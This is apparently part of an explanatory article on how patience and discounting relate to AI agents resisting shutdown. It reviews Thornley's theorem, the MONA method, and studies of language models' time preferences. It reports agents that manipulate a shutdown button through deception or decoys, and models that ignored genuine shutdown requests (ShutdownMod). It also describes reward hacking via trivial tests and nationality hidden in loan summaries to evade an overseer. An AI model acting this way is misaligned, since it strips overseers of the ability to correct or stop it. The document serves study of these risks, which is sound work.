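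| γ | Shutdown at the next step | Shutdown 50 steps from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 61 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 951 |

The most reward an agent would give up to avoid an imminent shutdown is one less than its effective horizon. Agents differ much more when the shutdown is distant. An agent with γ = 0.99 would then give up more than 1,000 times as much reward as one with γ = 0.9.

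The theorem gives how much an agent would sacrifice to manipulate the button, but not how much manipulation would require it to sacrifice. Thornley suggests that designers could train impatient agents by giving less reward for facts discovered later, and calls this approach promising. It remains unclear whether designers can ensure that manipulating the button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. Thornley also warns that less patient agents are generally less useful, and that an agent that looked only one step ahead would appear to be "flailing wildly", since each step may be very short.

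### Replies to the patience theorem

Thorstad's main reply is to another of Thornley's theorems, by which an agent that prefers to stay on will, under certain conditions, try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad answers that people usually ask for shutdown for a reason, so the request is evidence that carrying on could cause harm. An agent might therefore prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once asked, just as a dog may want to eat something in the street and still drop it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes may also value complying for its own sake.

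This reply also affects the patience theorem, because a patient agent gives more weight to the later harm. Suppose an agent learns from a shutdown request that staying on will be worth 1 per step for 20 steps and −2 per step from then on, while shutdown is worth 0. Staying on is better when γ is below about 0.947, so an agent with γ = 0.9 resists the request, while an agent with γ = 0.99 complies. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a patient agent will make sacrifices either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, depending on its goals and beliefs.

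Thornley doubts that designers could rely on training an agent to dislike manipulating the button. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, such as blocking access to the button, but not misleading the operator or building a decoy. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity. A patient agent would give up more to find a method that its training did not cover. Thorstad replies that this worry assumes an agent with little concern for what people want, and that failing to do everything people want is much less serious than ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Neither argument settles how strongly future systems will care about people's requests.

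One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It could have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It could then be fully patient within any lifespan and still have no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer one. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to behave like this in grid worlds where the agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. They reward agents for collecting as many coins as possible given the game's length, and for making each length equally likely. The trained agents do nearly as well as possible on both measures.

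Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful, because a longer game often allows an agent to do more good. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers N. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets N coins, while an agent that makes both lengths equally likely gets (N+1)/2 on average. The loss grows without limit as N increases, but it is always less than half of N. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters.

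### What plays the part of γ in a trained system

A trained system may not have a discount factor of its own. At least three quantities, which can differ from one another, could take its place: the training algorithm's discount factor, the length of a training episode, and the time preference of whatever goals the system has learned.

The training discount factor determines how much credit an action gets for a later reward. At γ = 0.9, an action 50 steps before a reward gets about 0.5 per cent of the credit it would get without discounting. Training with this discount factor would rarely teach an agent a 50-step plan to prevent shutdown by rewarding the result. The agent could still learn such a plan another way, for instance from text about agents that resist shutdown.

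Episode length limits what training can reward even when γ = 1. Suppose every training episode lasts 100 turns. Preventing a shutdown that would end the episode at turn 60 can increase the agent's reward, so training may reinforce this, but preventing a shutdown at turn 101 doesn't affect reward. Training therefore can't distinguish an agent whose goal is to complete the present task from one whose goal is to complete as many tasks as possible over many years, if both act alike for the first 100 turns. Only the second agent has a reason to prevent shutdown after the present task is over.

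The time preference that matters for Thornley's theorem is that of the agent's learned goals, which designers do not set directly. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner (2022) cautions that a trained agent need not pursue reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these may represent some other goal. A person who learned to be kind because others praised it might stay kind when nobody is watching. Similarly, an agent trained with a low discount factor could learn a goal about the distant future, and one trained with a high discount factor could learn to care only about the present task.

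Two discount factors are comparable only if they apply to steps of the same length. *IterResearch* (2025) describes a research agent trained with a discount factor of 0.995 per step, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps. If the agent wrote 500 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time) at each step, this would equal a discount factor of about 0.99999 per token.

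### What discounting does in training

Discounted training can make language models reach their answers sooner. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning before answering. A correct answer earned a reward of γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and a wrong answer earned 0. A separate reward for correct formatting was not discounted.

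With γ close enough to 1, an optimal policy first maximises the chance of a correct answer and then, among equally accurate policies, minimises the length of successful attempts. Ayoub and colleagues use Blackwell optimality to prove this for a limited set of policies. If γ is too low, the best policy may be a quick guess. For example, suppose a guess is correct with probability 0.9 and a careful answer is always correct but takes one step longer. The guess is then better whenever γ is below 0.9.

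The following results are typical of the experiments.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

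Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors and kept the one that gave the shortest responses without lowering training accuracy. The table therefore shows that a suitable value exists, but not that every value near 1 would work. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower discount factors shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy.

Discounting has a less favourable effect on agents that use tools. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks across several applications, such as changing one alarm and turning off the others. After each turn, they measured how many of the task's requirements the agent had met and rewarded any progress. They used γ = 1, and the total reward stayed finite because the number of turns was limited. When they added discounting, trajectories became shorter but the agents failed more of the hard tasks. Undiscounted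 training did better at all three model sizes.

With the largest model, the undiscounted method completed 79 per cent of tasks. A rival method that used the same progress rewards with its default discount factor of 0.95 completed 57 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute the rival's weak results to its discount factor. A discount factor of 0.995 had a milder effect on the research agent in *IterResearch*, shortening its trajectories by 5.7 per cent on average.

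These experiments partly support Thornley's claim that impatience reduces usefulness, but they do not show that discounted training makes an agent easier to shut down. In all of them, finishing the task sooner increases the discounted reward, so the agents learn to hurry. An agent that expects a reward of 1 for finishing loses more discounted reward from an interruption the closer it is to the end. At γ = 0.9, it loses 0.005 if interrupted 50 steps before the end and 0.9 if interrupted one step before.

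### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent can learn to carry out long plans even if it is trained to maximise only the reward for its current action, as if γ were 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, in which the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of each step without seeing how it turns out.

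The aim is to stop agents from learning plans that earn high reward in ways their designers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control future states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control them at every later step. They tested the method in three settings.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, its observed reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
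- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. With MONA, it did not.
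- **Moving boxes.** An agent in a grid world earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended.

Blocking the camera resembles preventing shutdown, because in both cases the agent takes steps that earn nothing at first to keep collecting rewards for longer. In the corridor example, a MONA agent would be rewarded for a preventive step only if the step itself looked good to the overseer. An agent with no patience of its own can also be useful if the overseer supplies the foresight, which qualifies Thornley's link between patience and usefulness.

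Under MONA, the agent can still resist shutdown in a single step, and it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of its current action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of a model completed the loan task, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. They also say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model could still pursue such plans because of a character it acquired in other ways. The agent also cannot learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise, so it may perform worse than an ordinary agent.

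### Measuring the time preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models with questions designed for people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that offers a choice between less money now and more money later. They used the answers to estimate a hyperbolic discount rate k, which gives a reward D days away a weight of 1/(1+kD). People have a rate of about 0.013, at which a reward loses half its value after 77 days. The models' rates were three to eight times lower, so a reward would take about 230 to 620 days to lose half its value.

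These preferences were not stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. The small model they studied most closely chose the ten-year option about half of the time, whatever the amount. Some leading models chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

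Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the small model's time preference without retraining it. They added a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which raised the odds of it choosing a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. This is further evidence that the training discount factor does not fix how a model weighs the future.

Other studies find that language models' answers also depend on the question. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with a sample of people and measured how far prompts could change the models' choices. Reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow the expected pattern of waiting more often when the extra reward is larger and less often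 when the delay is longer.

*EconEvals* (2025) describes a test in which a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. If the model's choices are consistent enough, the test finds the annual interest rate that fits them best. A rate of 5 per cent would correspond to a discount factor of about 0.95 per year. In a further test, the prompt specifies an interest rate and the model has to apply it.

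A model's choices about money are an imperfect guide to how it would treat its own shutdown. Someone who can borrow and save should often choose according to market interest rates, however patient they are, so the model may just be giving financial advice. Its preferences about its own future actions could be quite different.

Tests of shutdown itself suggest that unfinished work can affect whether a model complies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks for seven models. Some models continued even after verifying that the request was genuine, sometimes giving the reason that they had nearly finished. In one set of programming tasks, the share of requests that models did not follow rose from 0.3 per cent early in the recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. In another set, it peaked around the middle, so being close to finishing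 is at most part of the explanation.
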